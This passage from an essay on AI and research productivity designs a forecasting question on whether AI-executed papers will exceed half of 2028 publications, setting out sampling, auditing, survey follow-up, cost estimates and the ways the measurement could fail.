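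LEAP's weakness is harder to fix, because the experts answered a question about keywords. Their answers are also more than a year old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel has begun to revisit old questions, but the one it revisited was about AI's effect on society.

### A model question

Questions about paper counts can have clear answers. Tamay wrote one for Metaculus on the number of AI papers that arXiv would receive in 2019, and specifying the source, year and subject left little room for dispute. Forecasters predicted 27,400 papers and the actual count was 27,050, an error of 1.3%. Their task was easier because the question closed at the end of October, when most of the year's papers were already out.

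AI's share is harder to establish than a count, because someone has to find out how researchers produced each paper. A usable question might read: "Will AI-executed and autonomous papers make up more than half of the research papers published in 2028?" It would need rules like these:

1. The whole is every item that Scopus labels an article, review or conference paper with a publication year of 2028, as the database stands on 1 July 2029.
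2. The organisers draw 1,000 items at random with a published program, replacing any that are not research papers.
3. They ask each paper's authors who chose the question, did the analysis and wrote the draft, and request the code, early drafts and records of AI use.
4. Two auditors with no stake in the result independently assign each paper to one of the four degrees. A third settles disagreements, and uncertain cases get the lower degree.
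5. Physical work does not affect the degree, so a paper can be AI-executed even if people ran the experiments.
6. The organisers follow up a random quarter of the authors who do not reply, offer them more money, and give each of their answers four times the weight.
7. The question resolves Yes if the estimated share is above 50%, and the organisers publish the percentage for each broad field by the end of 2029.

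The judges resemble those in the Manifold bet on autonomous AI research, but a random sample replaces that bet's "top 20" papers.

The follow-up could change the answer. Suppose replies come in for 600 of 1,000 papers, and 45% of those 600 are AI-executed or autonomous. If the follow-up gets replies for 100 of the other 400, and 65% of those are AI-executed or autonomous, the estimate for the whole sample is 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 65%, or 53%. Without the follow-up, the organisers would have reported 45%, a minority. The margin of error is wider, though, at about 4 points either way compared with 3 if everyone had replied the first time.

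This audit would cost roughly $460,000. Two auditors would each read the 700 papers with replies. If they spend two hours on each paper and earn $95 an hour, the rate Anthropic's team assumed for a researcher, their work would cost $266,000. A third auditor for a fifth of the papers would add about $27,000. Paying $100 to each of the first 600 respondents and $500 to each of the other 100 would cost $110,000, and an organiser might cost $60,000.

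The organisers could start with 200 papers for about $140,000. The margin of error would be about 10 points, which is enough to judge the forecast unless AI's share is between 40% and 60%.

Getting forecasts on the question would be comparatively easy. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on standard questions, although nobody yet knows how well they do on less conventional ones, such as how AI's share would change if journals accepted AI authors. Asking separately about each field and year would build a track record faster, but the results would be related, because one advance in AI could raise the share across fields and years.

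The audit could still give the wrong answer. If AI had produced 60% of the papers, but researchers claimed a fifth of those as their own work, the measured share would be 48% and the question would resolve No. The stigma of using AI gives researchers a reason to do this. Records of AI use would expose some of them, but others would have deleted their records or never kept any.

Scopus could also change what it covers. If it dropped journals because agents had flooded them with weak papers, AI's share would fall without any change in how researchers work. The organisers could limit this by saving the list of journals at the start of 2028 and reporting a second figure for that list. They could do less about the delay between research and publication. Many papers that appear in 2028 will report work from 2026 and 2027, when researchers had weaker agents.
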